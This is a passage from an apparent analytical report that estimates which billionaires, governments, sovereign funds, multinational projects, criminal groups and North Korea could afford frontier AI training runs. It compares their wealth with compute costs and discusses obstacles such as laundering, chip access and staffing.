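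The most relevant example is Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 H100 chips that opened in 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose wealth comes from the Danish drug company of the same name, paid for most of it. Gefion is useful for Danish scientists, but it has less than 1% of the chips needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days.

OpenAI's non-profit is the exception. It controls the company and owns shares in it worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. A 5% payout would be $6.5 billion a year. But this wealth exists because OpenAI turned to investors, and the non-profit would have to sell shares in OpenAI to fund another laboratory.

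### One person's decision

Individuals may still matter more than you would expect from these sums, because they can act without anyone's agreement. In October Musk wrote on X that he planned to offer a SpaceX share to every child in America, a gift worth about $10.5 billion, as Gerut reports. He hasn't made the gift yet, but the same sum would rent the chips for 13 runs like Grok 4's. To commit that much, a ministry would need a budget vote and a foundation would need its trustees' approval. A rich person can also accept losses that would alarm an ordinary board, and keep spending for reasons other than profit, such as fear of a rival or a wish to be remembered.

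In the first year or two, a personal fortune could get a cluster built quickly or pay for a run that no lender would finance. But OpenAI needed investors within four years of its founding, and xAI used them almost from the start and then needed a profitable parent. Musk could probably have funded xAI by himself in 2025, but he could not do so for long now, because SpaceX's AI capital spending is already running at about $66 billion a year. Other wealthy individuals could afford a single run, but to join the leading developers they would need customers or other people's capital almost immediately.

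## States: budgets, sovereign wealth funds and joint projects

Governments have much larger annual incomes than any billionaire. How much they could spend on AI depends on what voters and rulers will accept, and large state projects in the past give some idea of the limit. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. For a country that spends 2% of its output on defence, that would be a fifth of the defence budget.

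At that rate, any country with an economy of at least $1 trillion a year could pay for a $4 billion final run, the price on the mid-2026 trend. About twenty countries have economies that big. Research compute for a programme on Grok 4's scale costs up to $8.4 billion, and about eleven countries have the $2.1 trillion economy needed to pay for that. Matching Anthropic's compute bill of $40 billion a year would take an economy of $10 trillion. Only the United States and China have one, though the European Union would qualify if its members paid together.

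### What each way of paying buys

A state that pays from its budget can have a model of its own. A ministry or public laboratory hires the engineers, rents or buys the machines and keeps the weights, so the government decides who may use the model and whether to publish it. The government also pays for every failed experiment, and it may have to defend the project in several budget votes before the project produces results. Civil service pay also makes it hard to hire researchers, since the leading companies offer some of them millions of dollars a year.

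A sovereign wealth fund buys shares in a company instead. It can usually do this without a budget vote and may make a profit, but the company's managers keep control of the model.

A government can also steer private firms by subsidising them, guaranteeing their loans or promising to buy what they make. Like Broadcom's backing for Anthropic's chips, a guarantee costs little unless the borrower defaults. In return, the government gets what the contract specifies, such as computing time or a version of the model for its own offices. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about what it would cost to rent the computing power for Grok 4's final training run, but the contracts pay for work with models that the companies still own.

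States can compel suppliers as well as pay them. The US Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and Berg and Ho note that officials used it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. A billionaire has no such power to get chips from Nvidia sooner.

### A US national project on paper

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI at the head of its list of proposals in November 2024. Earlier that year, "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, had predicted that by about 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed such a program.

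Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how large a training run a government project could carry out. They assumed that the government would have ample political support, pool the private sector's chips, and spend at the peak rate of the Manhattan Project ($122 billion a year in today's economy) or the Apollo Moon programme ($244 billion).

Their first method takes three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% of it going on hardware. A dollar spent on H100s buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and they let this improve by 30% a year:

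0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second

At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double that to 1.2 × 10²⁹. The second method is to project Nvidia's sales to American customers, who would own about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

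The two methods give similar answers because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, close to the Apollo rate. Most of the gain would therefore come from pooling the companies' chips in one project, and much less from government money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

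The estimate now looks cautious on both money and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, three times the Apollo figure, although not all of it is for AI or in the United States. Chips are also more plentiful. The total sold worldwide had reached 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if that total only doubled each year, it would reach 80 million by the end of 2027, and the project would need a third of it.

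The timetable looks much too optimistic. It was based on three years of purchases starting in 2025, but the US government has left frontier training to private companies. A project approved in 2027 would have to take over chips that other people own and that developers need to serve paying customers. Taking the large clusters for 100 days would shut down much of that business.

Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably also too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming chips became 40% more efficient each year. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same chips would need about 18 gigawatts, which is most of what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027.

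If the project had kept to its timetable, its lead would have been large but temporary. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would take the largest ordinary run to about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be about seven times as large, a lead of fifteen months at that growth rate. Preparation might use up some of that lead, because developers usually test their methods at intermediate sizes before a much larger run, and these tests take time regardless of funding. Berg and Ho also point out that a war over Taiwan could persuade Washington to start a project but would cut off many of the chips.

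### What governments have committed

The American government's computing plans are small compared with private ones. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it is working with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training in about 67 days, but it will also have to serve scientists in many other fields.

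China's spending is harder to add up because it passes through national funds, provinces, cities and state banks. A national AI fund created in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and the third round of the state's chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion). In mid-2025 Bank of America forecast AI investment in China of up to $98 billion that year, including up to $56 billion from government. If that is roughly right, the Chinese state was probably spending more on AI than any other government. Even so, at that rate it would need about thirteen years to spend what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

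Some of this money has produced little usable compute. Chinese media reported in 2025 that many new data centres were largely idle, often because local governments had built them in places with little demand. Beijing has also told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, which guarantees a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers but makes training slower for now. The Chinese models that drew the most attention abroad were developed with less state support. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American developers in January 2025.

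The European Union has the most detailed public plan. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for several large computing centres called gigafactories (European Commission, *AI Gigafactories*). By July 2026 the plan had grown to about €30 billion ($34 billion) for up to seven sites. The EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors the rest (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026).

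Public funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is a promise to buy computing time. Private operators have to finance and build the sites, and governments pay once the machines are running. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027, which it has not yet adopted.

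According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), each site will have at least 100,000 advanced chips. But the tender requires only three times as many chips as Europe's best public AI computer has at up to four of the sites, and four times as many at up to three larger ones. If four times means 100,000 chips, three times means 75,000, and all seven sites would have about 600,000 once they had finished expanding. With Blackwell chips, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same as Colossus 2 has now.

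The first sites will probably open in mid-2028 at the earliest, since operators have up to 18 months after signing their contracts. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would by then use 125 times as much compute as Grok 4's. One of the larger gigafactories would need more than twenty years to complete such a run on Blackwell chips. The gigafactories could still be very useful for training smaller models and running existing ones.

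Europe's power prices are a smaller handicap than they seem. Electricity there can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). But electricity is such a small part of a data centre's yearly cost that even tripling its price would raise the total by only about 14%.

Finding customers may be harder. Open Future points out that the tender lets large foreign cloud companies be anchor customers, and that the EU's sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they sell from the sites. Europe could therefore end up subsidising sites where American companies rent much of the space. In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías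 de IA* (2026) ("Europe extends the deadline for AI gigafactories"). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids is only weak evidence that companies don't want to build the gigafactories.

South Korea and Britain are spending less but have clearer aims. In August 2025 South Korea chose five company-led teams to develop national models and began supplying them with chips, planning to drop the weakest team at each review. Its government proposed about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026, though this also covers robotics, worker training and much else. Britain has promised about £1 billion to expand the capacity of its public AI computers twentyfold by 2030. The most powerful so far, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100. Isambard-AI would need more than eight years to repeat Grok 4's training.

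| Funder and programme | Announced | Known to be spent or built | Training or general computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Solstice | 100,000 chips | No public total | General, including training |
| United States: defence contracts | Up to $0.8 billion | No public total | Neither; work with existing models |
| China: national AI fund | $8 billion | No public total | Neither; shares in companies |
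| China: all government AI investment | No single total | Up to $56 billion forecast for 2025 | Mostly general |
| Abu Dhabi: MGX's first fund | $49 billion | Stakes in 14 companies; no public total | Neither; shares in developers and data centres |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's stake in xAI | $3 billion | $3 billion | Neither; shares |
| EU: gigafactories | $34 billion, a third of it public | No sites yet; $1.1 billion of EU money committed | General, including training |
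| South Korea: AI budget for 2026 | $7 billion | No public total | Partly training national models |
| Britain: public AI computers | $1.3 billion by 2030 | $0.3 billion for Isambard-AI | General, including training |

Only South Korea's programme reserves money for training specific models, and none of the programmes reserves enough for a frontier run. Anthropic has $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). That is twelve times the public and private money in the gigafactory plan combined.

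### MGX and the Gulf's minority stakes

The Gulf states have put more money into frontier developers than any other governments outside the United States and China, mostly by buying shares. Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, a firm it conceived in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. MGX's founding partners are Mubadala, a $385 billion sovereign wealth fund, and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother.

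MGX closed its first fund in 2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Much of that money came from outside investors. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* lists other Gulf sovereign funds, foreign pension funds and large institutions among them, and describes MGX as closer to a global asset manager than to a traditional state fund. MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year, about a quarter of Anthropic's current compute bill.

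MGX has invested in three competing developers. It helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and it joined xAI's $20 billion round. It also bought shares in Anthropic's later $65 billion round and in Anthropic's public offering. By 19 November it had made a paper profit of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares.

MGX doesn't publish the size of its stake in Anthropic, but the profit allows a rough estimate. At that day's share price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, so a stake with a $20 billion profit must be worth more than 1.1% of the company. If MGX had bought all its shares at the May round's $965 billion valuation, the stake would be worth about $45 billion, or 2.5% of the company. The actual stake is probably between 1% and 3%.

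A stake of that size gives MGX a share of any profits and probably easier access to executives than an ordinary customer has. It gives MGX almost no control, because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their controlling share, it follows the way other shareholders vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. MGX's votes could therefore matter in a dispute among the founders. Of the other two companies, OpenAI is controlled by its non-profit and the other by Musk. A shareholder in any of the three has no automatic right to the weights, extra computing time or a say in what the company trains next.

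A government can do much more with a small stake in a company if it already has power over that company. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. ByteDance also needs Beijing's permission for much of what it does in China. Abu Dhabi has no such power over a company in San Francisco, even if it owns a larger percentage.

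Saudi Arabia has taken a similar approach on a smaller scale. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in xAI, and those shares later became SpaceX shares (Hancock 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). Qatar's and Oman's state funds invested in xAI in 2024.

Abu Dhabi may get more influence from the data centres on its own land. Stargate UAE, which G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies, is a one-gigawatt cluster on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Hancock gives a cost of about $30 billion for the whole campus, but that probably covers only the first gigawatt, since five would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. The first 200 megawatts should open by the end of 2026. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that capacity could repeat Grok 4's training in eight weeks. The Emirates could refuse to let a tenant expand or, in a crisis, take over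 the machines. But the United States could then stop sending new chips, which would quickly make the campus less valuable.

### A state's own model

Abu Dhabi has also trained its own models, and the comparison with MGX is useful because the same government was behind both. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and token:

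6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The institute's training run used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. At 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $6 million today, which is comparatively small. The run gave the institute weights that it could study, change and publish without needing permission from an AI company in California.

Switzerland did something similar two years later, when its public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than twice as much as Falcon. Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 80 times as much as Apertus. Falcon and Apertus were both serious research projects, but neither shows that a state laboratory can keep up with frontier developers.

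Abu Dhabi could afford to build a national model, since even $10 billion, one year of MGX's planned spending, would cover the research compute for a programme on Grok 4's scale. But MGX's outside investors expect a profit, and spending their money on a model with few customers would be hard to justify. MGX's existing investments also spread the risk, because it can profit whichever of the three developers does best, whereas a national laboratory would have to find the right methods itself.

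The main reason to train a national model anyway is that nobody abroad can withdraw it. A government could get some of this security much more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. It would know less about how the model was trained, and it would still need a new one when better models came out. That is probably a good trade-off for most public services, but less so for an intelligence agency that worries about hidden behaviour in a foreign model, or for a government that expects developers to stop publishing their best weights.

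### Several states, one project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training together with private companies. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment if it went well and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Later they might seek agreements with their adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and more secure than one run by a large technology company or a single state, and less likely to provoke rivals.

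The case also rests on cost. Belfield expected the largest runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which almost no company could raise. Companies have since raised money on that scale, so the United States no longer needs allies to pay. The argument still holds for everyone else except China. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce about $33 trillion a year, slightly more than the United States. If each contributed 0.12% of its output, they could match Anthropic's compute bill.

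The members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already share costs this way, paying roughly in proportion to their national incomes. But CERN's budget changes slowly and is about $1.5 billion a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks. An AI project that kept up with the frontier might have to ask its members each year for two or three times as much as the year before. The EU's difficulty in promising €4 billion beyond 2027 suggests how hard that would be.

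Members would also have to agree on a site. A single large cluster is better for training, but every government wants the jobs and the security of having the machines at home. Work on ITER, the international fusion reactor, stalled for about a year and a half while France and Japan competed to host it. At the current pace of growth, the largest training runs would become about eleven times bigger in that time. The gigafactories avoid having to choose one site by using up to seven. Even so, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest hubs, but the tender allows only three. Spending the whole €30 billion on one site would buy nearly a gigawatt, enough for a cluster about as powerful as Colossus 2.

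Members of a joint project may find access to the finished model the hardest thing to settle. CERN publishes its results, but the members of an AI project might consider the weights too dangerous to publish. If every member got a copy, a thief could steal the weights from whichever country had the weakest security. If only the host had a copy, it could cut off the other members during a dispute, even though they had helped pay for the model. One compromise would be to run the model at a few protected sites and guarantee each member a share of the computing time. Governments would then need rules on military use and on members leaving, and they would have to write them before anyone knew what the model could do.

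A project led by Washington would have the best access to chips, and Belfield sees that access as the main reason for allies to join. Their dependence on American chips would also give the United States the most say in how the model is used. A project without the Americans would be freer to make its own rules but would still need American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm for the gigafactories. These may help, but they normally don't oblige a company to deliver. Export controls have changed often enough since 2022 that the members of a joint project would want most of its chips on site before training anything.

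## Criminal groups, armed groups and stolen money

Crime as a whole appears to generate enough money to pay for any training run, but no single criminal has all of it to spend. Cryptocurrency addresses linked to crime received at least $154 billion in 2025, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. That estimate, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, is nearly four times Anthropic's compute bill at its latest yearly rate. It adds up payments among a huge number of people.

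### From transactions to disposable funds

The gross value of transactions counts every payment, so the same money can be counted many times as it changes hands. Revenue is what a group takes in from its drugs, ransoms or frauds. Profit is what remains after it has paid suppliers, smugglers, fighters and corrupt officials. Only some of that profit ends up as money that one decision-maker is free to spend.

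Most of the $154 billion is gross transaction value. Of that total, $93.3 billion went through A7A5, a token tied to the Russian rouble that helps Russian businesses trade despite sanctions. All the A7A5 tokens were worth only about $0.5 billion in late 2025, so the average token changed hands nearly 200 times that year. Many of these payments were probably for ordinary goods.

Researchers disagree on the size of this flow. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives a similar total of $158 billion for 2025 but only $72 billion for A7A5, which is $21 billion less than Chainalysis's figure. That gap is about ten times what North Korea stole that year. The two companies' estimates for everything else are closer. Chainalysis's total is about $61 billion without A7A5, and TRM Labs' is about $65 billion without sanctioned entities.

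Those remainders will probably grow as investigators identify more addresses. Chainalysis first put the 2023 total at $24.2 billion, then raised it to $46.1 billion a year later in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. TRM Labs also leaves out crimes that begin with ordinary cash, including most drug dealing. Cryptocurrency totals therefore miss much crime. They also greatly overstate what any one criminal could spend.

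### What the largest groups earn

Drug trafficking is probably the largest criminal market. Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, estimated worldwide drug sales at $426 billion to $652 billion in 2014. The United Nations estimated that cocaine alone produced gross profits of $84 billion in 2009. That is the amount left after subtracting little more than the roughly $1 billion that coca farmers earned. Traffickers still had to pay for smuggling, dealing and bribes out of this, and the rest was spread over thousands of separate businesses.

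Even the most famous drug trafficker may have had much less money than people assume. In 2019 an American court ordered Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a former leader of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, to forfeit $12.6 billion. Prosecutors got that figure by multiplying the quantity of drugs he moved over about 25 years by their price. It amounts to sales of roughly $0.5 billion a year, and prosecutors had found almost none of the money.

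Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, earn far less than drug traffickers. Chainalysis counted about $1.25 billion in payments to these gangs in 2023, a record, and about $0.8 billion in 2024. LockBit, for a time the most active gang, collected around $500 million over four years, according to American prosecutors. Its leader kept about $100 million, because the hackers who carried out the attacks took most of each ransom. His share would rent the chips for an eighth of Grok 4's final run.

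Armed groups that hold territory can tax the people living there. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and less than half as much in 2016. UN monitors put the Taliban's income before they took power in Afghanistan at between $300 million and more than $1.5 billion a year. Both groups had tens of thousands of fighters to pay, and Islamic State was also trying to run cities. If a commander had diverted $0.8 billion to a computing project, the group might soon have lost the territory it taxed.

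Scam networks have produced the largest known criminal fortune. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that they take about $64 billion a year from victims worldwide. In October 2025, American prosecutors filed a claim to 127,271 bitcoin, worth more than $14 billion. They said the coins came from wallets controlled by Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Holding Group, according to Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin*. An earlier case against scam proceeds involved $225 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $225M in Funds*.

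If the prosecutors are right, Chen is the best example of a criminal with enough money for frontier AI. The bitcoin would have paid for 17 runs like Grok 4's, or for all the research compute of a programme on that scale. His group also owned property developments and a bank, so for years it could have approached a cloud company as a respectable customer. Prince Group denies wrongdoing. The United States now holds the bitcoin, but China disputes its right to do so. Much of the bitcoin's value came from a rise in its price, and Chen could have turned that gain into cash only by selling a very large number of coins without anyone asking where he got them.

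### North Korea's thefts

North Korea's hackers steal for a state whose leader can decide how to spend the money. They took a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike reported in Fortune (2026). That was enough to rent the chips for two training runs like Grok 4's, but it is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

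North Korea broke its 2025 record for cryptocurrency theft in 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the thefts for 2026 at $7.4 billion by the end of October, more than the country had stolen in the previous nine years combined. Most of that came from one attack on 29 October, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. They got in through an engineer's laptop and a weakness in the system for approving transfers, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

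$7.4 billion would pay for nine runs like Grok 4's, or about 75% of Anthropic's compute spending for three months. North Korea will keep much less, because the companies and organisations that control some of the stolen tokens froze nearly $2.7 billion within a day or so. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American courts have since authorised the Justice Department to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. Binance got back its first $28 million on 2 December.

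The thieves still held another $2.4 billion at the end of October, in assets that no issuer can freeze. If they also keep everything else that escaped the freeze, they will have $3.7 billion. But they have to sell it, and nearly a month after the theft, researchers described the launderers as only moving closer to turning some of it into cash, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). A researcher told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers kept a fifth, North Korea would get $1.9 billion to $3.0 billion. That would pay for two or three runs like Grok 4's, but not a $4 billion run on the mid-2026 trend.

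Training a model would also have to compete with weapons for the stolen money, which analysts expect to go to missiles, nuclear weapons and conventional forces. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts North Korea's economic output in 2025 at about $29 billion and the Binance theft at 22% of that. If North Korea spent the same share of its output on AI as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend about $116 million a year. But that share is a poor guide to what North Korea would do, because by American estimates it already spends about a quarter of its output on its armed forces. It has also earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, so it might be able to afford an AI project without giving up its missiles.

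North Korea would find the chips much harder to get than the money. US export controls largely prevent it from buying or renting them openly, and smugglers probably took fewer AI chips into all of China in 2024 than one Grok 4-sized cluster needs. North Korea would have to get more than that from the same smugglers, while competing with Chinese technology companies that can offer them steady business.

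Electricity might be less of a problem. North Korea generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, according to South Korean estimates. A 200-megawatt cluster running year-round would use 7% of that, and newer chips might need half as much. That would be a lot for a country with regular blackouts, but its government can cut off a city's power without having to answer to voters. The United States and South Korea watch the country closely by satellite and would probably notice a large new data centre.

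### What North Korea's AI work has used

Known North Korean AI work uses very little hardware. 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* discusses reports that a Chinese trader sold the country more than 2,000 PCs and graphics cards. It suggests that the machines were for teaching people to program and hack, since they suit classrooms and are nothing like an AI cluster. If all 2,000 were graphics cards, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, which is a generous assumption, they would together need well over 200 years to repeat Grok 4's training, even if they could exchange results as fast as the chips in a data centre.

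North Korean hackers use models that other people have trained. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had set up language models on its own computers with three widely available programs (The Block, *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance*, 2026). Because the models run offline, no AI company can see what the group asks them. Kimsuky had also collected an AI coding assistant and speech-to-text tools, and Genians found signs that it wanted to use AI to develop malware and analyse data. Genians concluded that the group was adapting existing AI and not trying to create new models.

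This evidence concerns one hacking group, and a secret state laboratory would leave different traces. Still, outsiders have found no sign that North Korea has bought or rented enough chips for a frontier training run, although it has had enough money for one since at least 2025.

### A sect that paid for weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best historical example of a private group that spent a lot of money to gain a dangerous capability. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion (a little over $2 billion in today's money), while others are only a third of that. Members who joined its communes handed over their property, and the sect ran legal businesses, including a discount computer retailer.

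Aum recruited graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. The plant cost about $10 million, by one common estimate, and never worked as planned, but the sect made smaller amounts in its laboratories. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Its attempts at biological weapons failed.

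The table below compares Aum with other groups in which one leader or a small leadership controlled a lot of money. The last column divides each amount by $0.8 billion, the price of a run like Grok 4's.

| Who controlled the money | Largest estimate | Why less was available | Runs it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Zhi (alleged) | $14 billion | Hard to sell; now in American hands | 17 |
| North Korea, thefts in 2026 | $7.4 billion | Freezes, launderers' fees, weapons | 9 |
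| Aum Shinrikyo, in today's money | $2 billion | Partly land and buildings | 2 |
| Islamic State, 2014 | $1.9 billion | Fighters' pay and running cities | 2 |
| Taliban, before 2021 | $1.5 billion a year | Fighters' pay | 1 |
| LockBit's leader | $0.1 billion | Sanctions and criminal charges | 0 |

In theory, a few of these groups could have paid for a final training run, but only Chen and North Korea had anything close to the $3.5–8.4 billion that research compute for a programme on Grok 4's scale would cost.

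### Would criminals train a frontier model?

The usual argument that criminal and armed groups wouldn't pay for very large training runs has five premises: other crimes pay better, large purchases attract attention, laundering is slow and expensive, skilled staff are scarce, and existing models already do what criminals need. These premises don't apply equally to every group. Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test because it had money it didn't need to launder and wasn't trying to make a profit.

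**Other crimes very likely pay better than training a large AI model** for anyone who wants money. The Binance thieves needed months of preparation at most for a theft worth $6.36 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent years building a business before customers brought in that much. A gang would also struggle to sell access to its model, because most AI revenue comes from companies and consumers who pay openly, and few of them would send their data to a crime syndicate. But Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, wanted money mainly to prepare to survive and win a war that he had prophesied. North Korea is in between, because it steals for money but spends much of it on weapons that earn nothing. The lower profit would therefore deter most criminals, but not the groups that governments would worry about most.

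**Large purchases attract attention**, but the case of Aum Shinrikyo shows the risk of relying on this. The group bought chemicals and equipment through front companies for years. Neighbours complained of strange smells in the summer of 1994, but officials were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. The police didn't raid its main compound until two days after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

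A computing cluster is much harder to hide than a chemical plant, but renting one is legal. A sect with lawful income, a computer business and no criminal record would look much like any other unknown customer with money, and a cloud company might have no reason to turn it away. The risk of being discovered is a serious obstacle for North Korea and for a wanted trafficker, but it would have been a much smaller one for Aum in 1993 or for Prince Group before the American charges.

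**Laundering is slow and expensive.** North Korean launderers usually take about 45 days, according to Chainalysis findings reported in Payment Expert (2025). That is slow for a thief, but the delay hardly matters to a buyer who must then wait months for chips. The cost and the small size of the payments matter more. The Record reports that North Korean hackers typically launder money in pieces of about $500,000. At that size, laundering $0.8 billion would take about 1,600 transfers, and the buyer would then have to collect the money in the account of a company that could explain it to a data centre's bank.

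Launderers may also struggle to handle a sudden windfall. Chainalysis counted more than $82 billion in laundered cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The $3.7 billion that escaped the Binance freeze would be nearly a quarter of what those networks processed that year. Aum would not have faced these problems, because it got its money from believers and shops.

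**Skilled staff are scarce.** Only a few hundred or a few thousand people have worked on a frontier run, and a secretive group can't easily hire them or ask them for advice. Criminals can still attract talented people who lack that experience. Aum found scientists who believed in its cause, and Lee describes how North Korea selects students who are good at mathematics and science for three to five years of training in cyberwarfare.

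Aum's record suggests that this could be very costly. Its scientists worked in secret for a leader who expected quick results, and many of their projects went wrong. The sect could afford to spend $10 million on a plant that didn't work, but a failed training run on a rented Grok 4-sized cluster would have cost it more than a third of its assets, even by the most generous estimate of its wealth.

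**Existing models already do what criminals need.** Of the five points, this one has the best evidence. Criminals have been adapting free models since the early days of ChatGPT. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* cites WormGPT and FraudGPT, tools sold on criminal markets that may have been based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $24,000 on rented H100s today, but its users could download it for free. That is less than a six-hundredth of the compute threshold for the European Union's rules on the largest models, so, as Brookings points out, a law based only on a model's size would miss such tools.

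Thieves have made a lot of money with modest AI. In a scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer, North Korean hackers invited people to fake video meetings, where they played recordings of earlier victims and sometimes AI-generated videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures. They persuaded the target to install malicious software, presented as a fix for a technical fault. Greig reports that the hackers stole more than $400 million this way in 18 months. A better model might have improved the fake videos, but the hackers hardly needed one that cost $0.8 billion to train.

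Free models have also become much more capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. Government testers in Britain and the United States found it well behind the best American models at carrying out cyberattacks, though still useful for them. Running a model that size takes a few dozen H100-class chips, at a cost of perhaps $1–2 million, compared with 167,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation. Removing much of a published model's safety training also costs far less than training a new model.

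### A group that wants capability

Suppose a group like Aum appeared today with $2 billion, lawful income and no interest in profit. It would not need to launder its money, it might well find a landlord, and believers with science degrees might work for it unpaid. The first four premises would do little to stop it from trying. But it would have little reason to spend $0.8 billion on a run the size of Grok 4's, because the result might well be worse than a model it could download for free. It would get far more from spending a few million dollars on running a published model and the rest on whatever it meant to do with the model's help.

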